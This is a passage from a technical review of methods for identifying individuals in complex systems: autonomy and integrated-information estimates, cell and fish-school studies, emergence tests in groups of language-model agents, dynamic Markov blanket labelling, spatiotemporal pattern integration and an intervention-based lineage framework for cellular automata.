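The values for the swapped bits are exact because they come from known probabilities. A real window holds a limited number of samples, and the usual estimate of entropy, which treats observed frequencies as probabilities, is then too low on average. For K equally likely states and N samples, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Autonomy is the entropy of the present state plus that of the next state, minus the entropy of the two together. The last of these has K² possible values and therefore the largest shortfall. Combining the three gives an autonomy estimate that is too high by about

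(K − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits.

A group of binary units has two possible states with one member, four with two, eight with three and sixteen with four. The table shows how much autonomy a group of random coins would seem to have in a window of 100 samples.

| Members | Apparent autonomy | Per member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 2 | 0.06 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 3 | 0.35 bits | 0.12 bits |
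| 4 | 1.6 bits | 0.41 bits |

The true value is 0 in every row. The formula is less accurate when combinations of states outnumber samples, as they do for four members (256 combinations), but a direct calculation still gives about 1.5 bits. Short windows therefore make large candidates look like better individuals, and dividing by group size doesn't remove this effect. To make the error for four members as small as the error for two, the analyst needs about 2,500 samples instead of 100.

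Non-closure estimates are too high for the same reason, so a closed group will almost never score exactly 0. To find out how large the estimates would be without any real connection, analysts commonly shuffle the next states among the samples. This destroys their relation to the present states but keeps the number of samples and the frequency of each state. After many shuffles, the average estimate measures the error, and the 95th percentile can serve as a threshold. If an analyst tests all 254 groups that can be formed from eight units, about 13 will exceed that threshold by chance, so the threshold has to be stricter when there are many candidates.

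Estimates can also be corrected directly, as Riedl (2025) did for short games between AI agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. One of his two corrections adds half a count to every possible state, so that states missing from a short record don't get a probability of zero. The other, the Miller–Madow correction, adds the expected shortfall back to each entropy estimate. He also reduced each agent's state to two values and tested pairs and triplets instead of the whole group. Even with two values each, ten agents have 1,024 possible group states, far more than the rounds in a game could cover.

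### Long windows link unrelated units

A longer window provides more samples, but the system may change during the window. Suppose two unrelated units are both off for the first half of a window and on for the second half. Across the whole window, each unit has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair also has a joint entropy of 1 bit, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the most that two binary units can have. Within each half, it is 0 because neither unit changes. At lag 1 in a 100-step window, each unit also seems to have an autonomy of about 0.93 bits, although it changed only once. The record is non-stationary, meaning that the probabilities of the states change over time.

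Ordinary shuffling makes this error harder to detect. If the analyst shuffles one unit's states across the whole window, the mutual information falls almost to 0, and the original 1 bit looks highly significant. Shuffling only within each half leaves it at 1 bit, which shows that the link depends entirely on the common switch. Shuffling within short blocks works similarly when the analyst doesn't know where the change is. The analyst can also subtract a common trend or put a window boundary at the change point.

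If the system can be run repeatedly, the analyst can avoid pooling data from different times. Rajpal and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of an ecosystem for each of several mutation rates and estimated autonomy at each generation across the runs. In the simulations, species reproduce at rates that depend on which other species are present, and long stable periods alternate with reorganisations in which most species are replaced. A time window that covered a reorganisation would mix data from two communities.

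At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species had more autonomy per member than single species. The best size was five or six at rates up to 0.03 and three at 0.04. At 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest, and from about 0.05 no stable populations remained. When every species affected every other equally, no group larger than two stood out, so the result seems to depend on the pattern of interactions. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the larger groups' higher scores, because 10,000 runs are a large sample for groups of this size and the estimator assumed bell-shaped distributions instead of counting separate states. But the scores are averages over many groups of each size, and a group didn't have to be closed to score well. They show the scale at which prediction works best but don't identify or count individuals.

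### Cells that are closed for part of their lives

Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026), in *Community First Theory*, looked for transient individuality in *Tetrahymena*, a swimming single-celled organism. They tracked 105 cells in seven small chambers, each of which started with one cell and ended with eight. A camera recorded each cell every 100 milliseconds. A cell's state was its kinetic energy, calculated from its speed, and its environment was the average energy of the other cells in the chamber. The researchers used the early, middle and last phases of each cell's life as windows and calculated NTIC separately for each phase.

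| Phase | Coupled | Closed | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Middle | 38% | 27% | 28% |
| Last | 75% | 13% | 10% |

A cell counted as coupled if its mutual information with the others and its NTIC were both above the 95th percentile of 50 shuffled versions, and as closed if only its mutual information was. The middle-phase NTIC also stayed close to zero when the researchers averaged the record over longer blocks of time, so the result doesn't depend on the 100-millisecond step.

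Ikegami and colleagues define closure differently from Krakauer and colleagues, who require non-closure to be zero. They argue that this stricter condition describes isolation, and that a cell can be autonomous while others still influence it. But NTIC is also zero for a coin that copies its environment, which has no autonomy. The cells' own past gave 0.94 bits about their next state on average and the other cells' state only 0.05, so the cells were not just copying their environment.

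The threshold is a bigger problem because a cell counts as closed whenever the test fails to detect a positive NTIC, which can happen either because the true value is zero or because the signal is weak and the record noisy. The thresholds ranged from 0.022 to 0.048 bits, while the average middle-phase NTIC was about 0.03. Some of the 27% may therefore be weakly coupled cells that the test couldn't distinguish from closed ones. The drop in coupling from 97% to 38% is large enough to suggest a real change during the cells' lives, but the exact share of closed cells is uncertain.

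### Integrated information and the time step

Autonomy can be high for a pair of unrelated units because it doesn't test whether the parts depend on each other. Integrated information, written Φ, measures how much the whole predicts beyond its separate parts. It comes from integrated information theory, which proposes it as a measure of consciousness, but researchers also use it simply to test whether a system holds together. There are several versions. One that Rajpal and colleagues calculated is

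Φ = I(whole now; whole next) − Σ I(part now; same part next).

For the swapping bits, Φ is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits at lag 1, where the count is one individual, and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 at lag 2, where the count is two. For two units that always hold the same bit, the formula gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because it subtracts the shared bit twice. A revised version adds the smallest amount of information that any part gives about the next state of any part, itself included, which raises the result to 0.

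With two or more units, Φ can be larger at a coarser time step if the units respond to patterns that last longer than one step. This can't happen for a single unit, as *Intrinsic units* explains, because noise accumulates with every step. For example, a unit that keeps its bit 90% of the time has 0.53 bits of autonomy over one step and 0.32 over two.

Suppose two units work in blocks of two steps. If one is on throughout a block, the other will be on throughout the next. Otherwise, the other has a 30% chance of being on at each step. Each unit's state at each step of the present block is set by an independent fair coin toss. If an analyst looks at only one step per block, a unit is on 65% of the time when the other was on in the previous block, and 30% of the time when it was off. If the analyst instead looks at whole blocks, and counts a block as "on" only if both steps are on, these figures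 become 100% and 9%. The contrast is much sharper because a unit is rarely on for two steps in a row by chance (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). A unit's state carries no information about its own next state, so all the information passes between the units, and Φ rises from 0.18 bits with single steps to 1.15 bits with blocks.

Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, tested whether Φ can reveal an unknown time scale. They simulated two noisy signals that affected each other after a delay of 10 steps. Φ was highest at 10 steps, both when they compared states that far apart and when they averaged the signals over blocks of that length. It still peaked there when the delay varied randomly between 9 and 11 steps. Longer blocks leave fewer samples, so they repeated the averaging from every possible starting point and combined the results.

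They then applied both methods to electrical recordings from the brains of 13 fruit flies, using two channels at a time, and found no such peak. Φ was largest at the shortest intervals when they compared separated states, and at the longest when they averaged over blocks. The ratio of Φ in awake flies to Φ in anaesthetised flies did peak at about 5 milliseconds, but only with separated states. A peak can identify the right time step in a simple system with one fixed delay, but in a real recording, whether one appears may depend on how the analyst changes the time scale.

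### Schools of two to five fish

Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Continuity and Discontinuity in Fish Schools via Integrated Information Theory*, calculated Φ for schools of two to five ayu, a Japanese river fish, in recordings of 10 to 15 minutes. Following one version of the theory, they compared different ways of cutting the system and used the cut that lost the least information. The time step was 0.05 seconds, roughly a fish's reaction time, and they repeated the analysis with 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. Each recording contained at least 12,000 of the 0.05-second steps, so sampling error should be small for groups of up to five.

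Fish have no obvious "on" and "off" states, so Niizato and colleagues counted a fish as on if another fish was within a certain distance, another was inside its field of view, and it was turning faster than a certain rate. They varied all three thresholds. Average Φ rose with group size, as it did in a standard computer model of flocking. But for two or three fish, Φ depended only on the distance threshold, while for four or five it also depended on the field of view and was higher when the field was narrow. The researchers interpret this as the appearance of leadership, because a fish at the front of the school may see no others when its field of view is narrow. Neither the flocking model nor ordinary mutual information showed the same change between three and four fish.

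With the longer steps, the break remained in most cases, but pairs of fish now had high Φ for some narrow fields of view, which the researchers call "followership". The turning threshold made little difference with steps of 0.05 seconds but mattered with longer ones. Changing the definition of a state had an even larger effect. When a fish counted as on if it swam close to the school's centre and in roughly the average direction, the break moved to between two and three fish.

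The study is good evidence that small schools of different sizes are organised differently, at least by this measure. It is much weaker evidence that a school becomes an individual at four members, because that number depends on what the analyst chooses to count as "on". Niizato and colleagues deliberately did not examine longer time scales, and they note that other breaks may appear there. Their version of Φ is practical only for systems of up to seven or eight units, so larger groups need an approximation or a simpler measure.

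### Groups of ten language-model agents

Riedl tested groups of AI agents playing a guessing game. In each group, ten agents running on the language model GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth around the target, so a group does better if its agents respond differently from one another.

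Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character with a name, occupation and personality. In the third, agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the others might do. Riedl defined an agent's state as its guess minus an equal share of the target, reduced to two values. He used a lag of one round because the totals tend to swing from one round to the next.

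One of his tests resembles integrated information. If V is the group's total error and X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' states, the score is

I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next).

The first test is positive if the group's error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate contributions added together. The second measures synergy between two agents' present states in predicting their joint next state. The third measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error. To find out where any structure came from, Riedl compared these scores with scores from two kinds of shuffled data, one with the agents' identities mixed up and the other with their records shifted in time relative to one another.

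The corrected scores of the first test were above zero in all three conditions, most clearly in the plain condition (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) and least clearly in the third (p = 0.02). The pair test was also positive in all three. But three agents together predicted the group's next error only in the third condition (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), where the third agent added little to the prediction from the best pair. Which condition produced the most unified groups therefore depends on the test. Riedl attributes this to different kinds of organisation: the plain groups had synergy without a common direction, while agents told to think about the others took complementary roles and worked towards the target.

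Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor overlapping information on its own predicted success, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014). The evidence that the third condition improved performance by increasing synergy was borderline (p = 0.053). Riedl repeated the experiments with four other models. Three gave broadly similar results, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop the totals from swinging.

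When Riedl ran the first test on each group separately, only about 3.5% of the groups were significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The result became highly significant only when he combined all the groups, so it supports a claim about groups of this kind in general but gives no basis for saying that any particular group was an individual. This is partly because the games are short. The first 15 rounds contain only 14 pairs of consecutive rounds, and the sampling error for three agents predicting a two-valued group error is then about 0.36 bits before correction, out of a possible 1 bit.

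Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use these experiments to illustrate how to test whether an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. They argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome. They also point out weaknesses in the tests. The first test can give a negative score when agents carry overlapping information, even if there is also synergy. Measuring synergy requires a definition of overlap, and researchers have proposed several, based on requirements that can't all be met at once. A full calculation is also impractical for six or more units, so a group of ten has to be tested through its pairs and triplets.

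Even a positive result would leave the group's boundary untested, because the same ten agents played throughout and Riedl didn't compare them with smaller or larger candidate groups. He also didn't measure non-closure, which would show how much the game's feedback adds to the prediction of the agents' next guesses. That feedback reaches all ten at once, so it acts as a common driver.

If agents joined or left during a game, a list of ten states would no longer describe the same group from one round to the next. The analyst could limit the test to stretches with constant membership, but these are short if turnover is fast, so they give poor estimates. The analyst could also describe the group by a single quantity that doesn't depend on who belongs to it, such as the total error. This can work for individuals whose material changes, but the analyst still has to decide at each moment which agents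 to include in the total.

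## Detecting boundaries that move across their parts

A sliding-window test has to start from a list of members. When members change faster than the window moves, an analyst can instead work out the members and the boundary at every time step in a single calculation. Beck and Ramstead do this by giving each element of a system a label that can change. Martin Biehl, Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani had earlier proposed looking for patterns in the history of the whole system, which requires no list of members.

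### Why fixed variables lose a moving object

Each variable in a model can describe a particle or a place. In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016) argue that neither choice works for following a bacterium in an imagined computer model of the whole biosphere. If the variables describe particles, an analyst who follows the bacterium's present particles ends up tracking waste scattered around it, because its metabolism keeps replacing them. If the variables describe places, this replacement is no longer a problem, but the bacterium swims out of any fixed set of places. So does a flame moving along a fuse, or a wave on water, which travels on while the water at each point mostly moves up and down.

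The measures of Krakauer and colleagues let an analyst choose new variables at each time step. Biehl and colleagues object that these measures average over all the histories a system could have, so the choice at a given time is the same in every history. Suppose someone lights a fuse at the left end in half of all runs and at the right end in the other half. After one minute, different particles are burning in the two sets of runs, so no single choice of variables picks out the flame in both.

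### Too many blankets

In a network of variables, the Markov blanket of one variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a house alarm that responds to movement and, independently, to power surges. A burglar or a cat can cause the movement. The blanket of "movement" therefore contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because an alarm during a surge is weaker evidence that something moved. Someone who knows the state of all four learns nothing more about whether something moved when a neighbour phones to say they heard the alarm.

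Blankets are so common that having one is no sign of being an individual. In a row of elements where each one's next state depends on its own present state and those of its two neighbours, every element has a blanket at every moment. That blanket has ten members: three elements one step earlier, three one step later, and the two nearest elements on each side at the same moment.

Much of the earlier work therefore also required a blanket to keep the same elements over time, which excludes flames. Allowing the elements to change includes flames but creates far more candidate blankets. With 200 elements and three labels (inside, boundary and outside), there are 3²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵, ways to label a single moment, before ruling out those that break the blanket condition. Beck and Ramstead therefore add a rule that prefers the labels giving the simplest adequate description of the whole system.

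### Labels that change over time

Their model describes the system with a few hidden variables instead of every element's separate behaviour. For one object, s summarises the outside, b the boundary and z the inside. Each can consist of several numbers, and they change according to

ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + noise

db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + noise

dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + noise.

Neither the inside nor the outside appears in the other's equation, so they can affect each other only through the boundary. They are independent given the boundary's whole path through time, but generally not given only its present state, because both may still depend on what the boundary did earlier.

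Each element i also has a label at each moment: S for outside, B for boundary or Z for inside. If p_i lists the probabilities of the three labels, the label equation is

dp_i/dt = T(b) p_i, with T_SZ = T_ZS = 0.

T is a matrix of rates at which elements change label. The two zeros prevent an element from going directly from inside to outside or back. For one object, the equation is short enough to write out:

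dp_S/dt = −αp_S + βp_B

dp_B/dt = αp_S − (β + γ)p_B + δp_Z

dp_Z/dt = γp_B − δp_Z.

Here α is the rate at which outside elements join the boundary, and β is the rate at which boundary elements move outside. Similarly, γ is the rate at which boundary elements move inside, and δ is the rate at which inside elements return to the boundary. All four rates may depend on the state of the boundary but not on s or z. With n objects there are 1 + 2n labels, because each object has its own boundary and inside but all share one outside.

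The label determines which hidden variable the element's measurements depend on. A fuel particle labelled "inside" should have the fuel level, oxidiser level and temperature that z predicts. When its label changes to "boundary", its measurements depend on b instead. Because labels can change, the object can move even if no element does.

Beck and Ramstead tested a simpler version in which the hidden variables follow linear equations and the rates of label change no longer depend on b. They also gave each label several "roles", so that elements with the same label can look different. For example, burned and unburned fuse look different but are both outside the flame.

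The algorithm fits this model as follows:

1. Estimate each element's label at every time step from the current estimates of the hidden variables.
2. Estimate the hidden variables again from the new labels.
3. Update the parameters, such as the rates of label change.
4. Repeat.

Both estimates use the whole record, so later measurements can change an element's earlier label. Beck and Ramstead used 50 rounds of training, repeated the whole procedure at least ten times for each test, and published the run with the highest score.

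That score is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = E[log p(data, hidden)] − E[log q(hidden)] ≤ log p(data).

"Hidden" covers everything the algorithm has to infer, q is its estimate of the probabilities of those hidden quantities, and E is an average under q. The right-hand side is the log of the probability that the model gives to the record. This probability favours simple models because a flexible model spreads its probability over more possible records. For example, a model of a fair coin gives any particular sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024. A model in which every bias is equally likely gives a particular sequence with five heads only 1/2,772, although it includes the fair coin as a special case. If all ten tosses are heads, the flexible model gives the sequence a probability of 1/11, much higher than the fair-coin model's 1/1,024.

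### Four simulated systems

Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls. When one ball swings into the row, the ball at the other end swings out. Beck and Ramstead simulated it with zero to three balls displaced at the start. An older static-blanket method based on the forces between the balls always found a single object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were moving. The dynamic method found two competing divisions.

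In the more common division of Newton's cradle, the object is whichever balls are swinging, on either side, and the stationary balls are the outside. The object crosses from left to right although no ball does. Balls carry the boundary label only during the brief moment of a collision, so the boundary has no members most of the time. In the other division, the stationary balls are the boundary, the balls on one side are the object, and those on the other side are the outside. The first division suggests one travelling individual, and the second suggests two groups that push each other through a barrier. Beck and Ramstead point out that people see the cradle in both ways, which makes both results sensible but leaves it unclear whether an analyst should count one individual or two.

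The burning fuse is the most relevant test for transient individuals, because some of the flames go out. The algorithm received 200 simulated flames, each measured at 200 places and 800 points in time. In the published result, the inside label follows the burning zone along the fuse, with a boundary in front of it and another behind. In one example, the flame goes out at about time 120 and the inside label disappears with it, so the method can date an individual's end without a rule for how long it must be inactive before it counts as gone. The hidden variable for the inside tracked heat release, while the variable for the outside was the best indicator of the flame's position.

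Some runs settled on less sensible divisions, such as one in which the inside was the burned fuse behind the flame and the boundary was the zone that gave off heat. The sensible division was the most common and had the highest scores, so appearance was not the only reason to choose it. But an analyst who ran the algorithm only once could still have reported the burned fuse as the individual.

The Lorenz attractor comes from three equations whose solution circles one of two centres and switches between them unpredictably. The system has only one element, a moving point with three coordinates. The algorithm labelled the point as the object near the left centre, as the outside near the right one, and as the boundary in between. This reasonably divides the point's behaviour into phases, but the boundary encloses no group of parts. An "object" in the algorithm's output can therefore be a mode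 of behaviour that comes and goes.

For the simulated cell, Beck and Ramstead used Particle Lenia, a program in which particles attract and repel one another depending on distance. A disordered soup of particles forms a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grows rotating, tail-like structures. The user allowed up to 11 objects, and the algorithm found five: the disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. The algorithm relabeled the membrane when it grew tails and the nucleus when it tightened, so the five did not all exist at the same time. If the membrane and the nucleus each remain the same object through these changes, there are three objects, and someone interested in the whole cell might count one. Eight particles located between the nucleus and the membrane also kept switching from one object to another.

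The four tests show that moving labels can work where a fixed list fails. They provide little evidence of how often the method would be right on real data, because all four systems are simulations and the main standard of success is whether the labels match human intuition.

### What the user still chooses

Beck and Ramstead present the method as a way to avoid arbitrary boundaries drawn by the user, but the user still chooses the maximum number of objects, the size of each hidden variable, the number of roles and what to measure. For the fuse, each hidden variable had four dimensions, and the algorithm typically used about seven of the 12 available roles. In the cell test, each boundary and each inside had a two-dimensional hidden variable and only one role, a restriction intended to encourage compact objects.

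The first three tests allowed only one object, so the algorithm couldn't return a count of two. The cradle seems to contain two groups only because a reader can treat the "outside" as a second object. In the cell test, the algorithm used fewer than half the available objects, which is some evidence that the preference for simplicity limits the count. Repeating the test with limits of 6 and 20 would show whether the count stays at five.

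The sampling interval matters because the two zeros in the label equation rule out direct changes between inside and outside. Suppose that at each step an element has a 10% chance of moving from inside to boundary, from boundary to inside, from boundary to outside, or from outside to boundary. If the instrument records only every second step, 1% of inside elements appear to move directly to outside, and if it records only every twentieth step, 27% do. Because the label equation excludes these changes, the algorithm has to explain them with wrong labels or extra noise. In the fuse, a particle that the front passes between two samples goes from unburned to burned without ever appearing to burn.

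The same example shows a limit that Beck and Ramstead acknowledge. In the simplified version, the labels don't respond to the object's state, so without new measurements their probabilities gradually become more equal. An element that is certainly inside now has a 39% chance of being inside after 20 unobserved steps, not far above the equal probability of one third. The linear equations also treat any nonlinear behaviour as noise, so the fitted model can divide up a record but can't reliably predict what the object will do next.

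### Patterns spread over space and time

In *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017) define an individual by how its parts relate to one another, without reference to a boundary. Their candidates are patterns, each of which specifies the values of some variables at some times and leaves everything else open. A pattern can occupy different variables at different times, and it can occur in one history of the system but not another. It counts as an entity if each part of it makes the rest more probable. For example, half a soap bubble rarely exists without the other half, and a bubble at one moment makes a bubble nearby more likely a moment later.

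To measure this, divide a pattern x into parts x_b, and call the division π. The specific local integration of the pattern is

mi_π(x) = log₂ [p(x) / ∏ p(x_b)].

It compares the probability of the whole pattern with the probability it would have if its parts were independent. The complete local integration is the smallest value over all ways of dividing the pattern into two or more parts:

ι(x) = min over π of mi_π(x).

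The pattern is an entity if ι(x) is above 0, so it is not an entity if even one way of dividing it gives parts that are independent or make each other less likely.

The smallest worked case has two bits, top and bottom, over three time steps. Each bit starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes, and neither affects the other. In the history considered here, the top bit is 0 and the bottom bit is 1.

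| Pattern | Probability | Weakest division | ι |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top bit at steps 1 and 2 | 1/2 | step by step: 1/2 × 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Top bit at steps 1, 2 and 3 | 1/2 | one step against the other two: 1/2 × 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Top bit at step 1, bottom bit at step 2 | 1/4 | top against bottom: 1/2 × 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Both bits at all three steps | 1/4 | top against bottom: 1/2 × 1/2 | 0 bits |

The measure never joins the two unrelated bits, whereas a search that maximises autonomy would. But it finds eight entities, because each bit has one pattern that covers all three steps and three that cover two of them, including one that skips the middle step. The number grows with the length of the record, since a constant bit observed for T steps gives 2^T − T − 1 entities. Ten steps give 1,013 for each bit and 2,026 in total, although nothing in the system has changed.

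An analyst could avoid this by counting only entities that are not part of a larger one, which gives two at any length above one step. An analyst can also reach the same answer in a less ad hoc way with a theorem from the paper. Biehl and colleagues sort all divisions of a complete history by their specific local integration and prove that the finest divisions, those that can't be split further without raising that score, consist only of entities and single values. In the example, the lowest score is 0, and the finest division with that score separates the history into the top bit and the bottom bit. At higher scores, several overlapping divisions are equally good.

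In a second version of the example, the pair of bits has a 97% chance of keeping its joint state at each step and a 1% chance of changing to each of the other three states. Some entities now switch from one bit to the other, as a moving individual would have to do. However, in the histories that Biehl and colleagues examined, the patterns that stay with one unchanged bit were more than ten times as integrated as the rest. Counting every pattern with integration above zero would include many very weak entities, so in practice an analyst would need a threshold.

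In their 2016 paper, Biehl and colleagues tested the idea on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid turn on and off according to their neighbours. On a 4 by 4 grid, they searched for the highest-scoring pattern of 14 cells per time step over three steps, and the chosen cells changed from step to step. When they shifted the starting state down by one cell, the original cells scored 39.8, while the same pattern shifted down kept its original score of 54.4. This is weak evidence, because they tested a single division, into individual cells, and a pattern of 14 cells nearly fills a grid of 16.

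Direct calculation is infeasible for larger tests. For a grid of 7 by 7 cells over three steps, storing the probability of every history would take about 10³⁰ petabytes. The measure also requires knowing these probabilities. An analyst with a single log doesn't have them and would need to estimate them from repeated runs or a model.

The main attraction of patterns is that they include identity over time. When two gliders (small patterns that travel across a grid) collide and one comes out, it might be a new glider, or one of the old ones that has absorbed the other. Biehl (2018) notes in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that methods which pick out structures one time step at a time, including an earlier form of the Markov blanket approach, can't distinguish these cases. Complete local integration could in principle distinguish them by showing whether the outgoing glider forms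 an entity with one of the incoming ones, but nobody has done the calculation for gliders. The same difficulty arises when one individual divides into several.

An entity of this kind need not be an agent. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) propose that an entity acts at a given moment if another possible entity could occupy the same variables in the same surroundings and then differ from it at the next step. No observer in those surroundings could predict which of the two would follow. By this definition even the constant top bit acts, since a 0 and a 1 can both occur next to the same bottom bit and stay different. They consider goal-directedness a further requirement for agents but leave it to later work.

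### Whether the boundary belongs to the model or the world

The idea that Markov blankets are the boundaries of living things comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes systems that maintain themselves as if they were predicting the causes of what they sense. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the principle's supporters have confused two ideas. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model that researchers use to work out which variables to take into account. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. The mathematics supports the first, but the second needs additional philosophical premises. In an earlier version of their paper, they compare the two to a map and the territory, and write that in ordinary modelling blankets "exist only as tools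 for the scientist".

In the house alarm example, the power surge belongs to the blanket of "movement", but nobody would call it part of a physical boundary around the movement. If the modeller adds a variable for the motion sensor between the movement and the alarm, and surges affect only the alarm, the blanket becomes the burglar, the cat and the sensor. The surge is no longer in the blanket, even though the house is the same.

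Beck and Ramstead reply that comparing models constrains the choice. A good label makes observations less surprising. A physicist who knows that a cluster of particles is a proton, for instance, knows its charge and mass and how it will behave, without any account of what happens inside it. A label that doesn't reduce uncertainty about anything is meaningless. The comparison can also be decisive, because if one way of labelling a record has an ELBO 10 units higher than another (in natural logarithms), and both bounds are equally close to the true values, the record is about 22,000 times as probable under the first.

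This answers the complaint that any boundary is as good as any other. It doesn't make the selected boundary a physical one, and Beck and Ramstead don't say that it does. They write that a blanket by itself only indicates a possible division of a system and that useful labels need not have any metaphysical significance, which puts them closer to their critics than the dispute suggests.

Others reject the terms of the debate. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) proposes a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as real boundaries. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, argues that neither kind of blanket can settle philosophical debates about where the mind ends.

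When a record fits several boundaries about equally well, the analyst may have to choose one according to their purpose. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, extends the algorithm of Beck and Ramstead to product design by penalizing boundaries that fail to do what the user needs. For example, a user might want a cup's outer surface to be between 35 and 45 °C. A boundary with a predicted temperature of 52 °C misses that range by 7 degrees, so the penalty is 7 times a weight that the user sets. If the data are completely uninformative, the requirements alone determine the kind of boundary, and in a simulation Possati ran with weak data, the requirements were the dominant influence. This is useful for a designer, but someone who wants to know how many individuals exist would be partly determining the answer by their choice of requirements.

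We also can't use model comparison to choose the sampling interval. The ELBO can rank models of the same data, but a record with one sample per second contains different data from a record with one per minute. Each record may have a clear best model with its own boundaries, and the two models' scores give no basis for preferring one record to the other.

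## Tracing individuals through division and merging by intervention

Two running copies of a program can hold exactly the same data. If an analyst compares only their contents, nothing distinguishes two individuals from one individual that the record lists twice. An experiment can distinguish them, because a change to one copy need not affect the other. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, uses such experiments to define individuals and to follow them as they split and merge. He developed the framework for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update in steps by a fixed rule, like the Game of Life. (Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text under his direction.)

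### Exact copies

The framework measures contents by description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces them. A million repetitions of "01" have a short description, while a million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the list of tosses. A program can also take something already known as input. If it is given one of two exact copies, it only has to repeat that input to produce the other, however complex the copies are.

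Even a complete record of the run may not be enough to trace an individual. Doubrovinski describes two automata in which every cell holds a pattern bit and a spare bit. Two distant regions, A and B, have the same pattern bits, and all the spare bits are 0. In the frozen automaton, nothing moves. In the shifting automaton, each spare bit moves one cell to the right at every step, but since they are all 0, the two records are identical. If someone changes the spare bits in A, the new values reach B in the shifting automaton but stay in A in the frozen one.

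The analyst also has to measure how much of a change reaches each region, as well as which regions it affects. In another pair of automata, a pattern moves one cell to the right at every step. The first automaton moves it intact, while the second keeps only one bit per cell, which records whether the cell's bits add up to an odd number. With a suitable starting pattern, both runs look the same, and a change to any cell can affect the same later cells in both. But if each cell has eight bits, the second automaton destroys seven bits of information per cell.

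### Lineages and their genealogy

A region is any finite set of cells at one time step. To disturb a region, the analyst replaces its content and lets the run continue. Individuals then follow from these steps, with a threshold of k bits throughout:

1. Link a region to one at the next step if their cells influence each other directly and the content changes by at most k bits.
2. Check whether disturbances pass from each region in a chain of links to all the later ones. If they do, the chain is a lineage.
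3. Put two lineages in the same individual at a given time if a disturbance made then passes from one to the other, either directly or through other lineages.
4. Connect individuals at consecutive steps if they have a lineage in common.

The result is a genealogy. An individual with two successors has split, and one with two predecessors has formed by a merger.

The change in content in step 1 is

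max{K(new | old), K(old | new)},

where K(new | old) is the length of the shortest program that produces the new content from the old. By itself, this doesn't locate simple objects, because an empty region drifting through empty space also changes very little. It's more useful for complex ones. If a region holds 10,000 random bits and k is 100, the chain needs roughly 100 steps or more to reach empty space.

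A disturbance passes if, for at least three quarters of all possible replacements, the later region determines the replacement to within k bits. A program of at most k bits must also locate the later region, since otherwise an analyst could collect the information from cells scattered across the grid. Two regions are separated if, for at least three quarters of replacements, the later one holds no more than k bits about the disturbance. If half of a large disturbance arrives, the regions aren't separated, but the test in step 3 doesn't join them either, so the genealogy can show two individuals that influence each other.

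For disturbances, the analyst can largely replace description length with counting. A region of 16 binary cells has 65,536 possible contents. If each leads to a different later result, the result leaves 0 bits of the disturbance unknown, and if they all lead to the same result, it leaves all 16 unknown. Doubrovinski shows that this count agrees with his definition up to a fixed constant. He also acknowledges that the test is close to Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani's older measure, information flow, which measures how much one variable depends on another when an experimenter sets the other's value instead of observing it. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) applied information flow to cellular automata in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*.

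### A square that becomes four

Under the parity rule, a cell's next state is 1 if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. A single 1 becomes four after one step, one on each side of the starting cell. After two steps there are again four, each two cells away from the start, because cells reached by an even number of routes are 0. After three steps there are sixteen, and after four steps there are four again, each four cells away.

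The same happens to any pattern. At every time that is a power of two, the rule produces four shifted copies of the pattern and adds them together. If the parent is a square of side q, the copies don't overlap from time q onwards, so there are four exact copies at every later power of two.

At other times, the four squares moving outwards hold the parent's information in scrambled form. For a parent of side 2 at time 3, the right-hand column of the eastern square is a copy of the parent's right-hand column. Each cell in the square's left-hand column is the sum of two parent cells, the left-hand cell in the same row and the right-hand cell in the other row, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. An observer can therefore read the right-hand column and subtract its cells, with the rows swapped, from the left-hand column to recover the rest of the parent. The same method works column by column for any size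 and time, so an observer can fully recover any disturbance of the parent from any one of the four squares.

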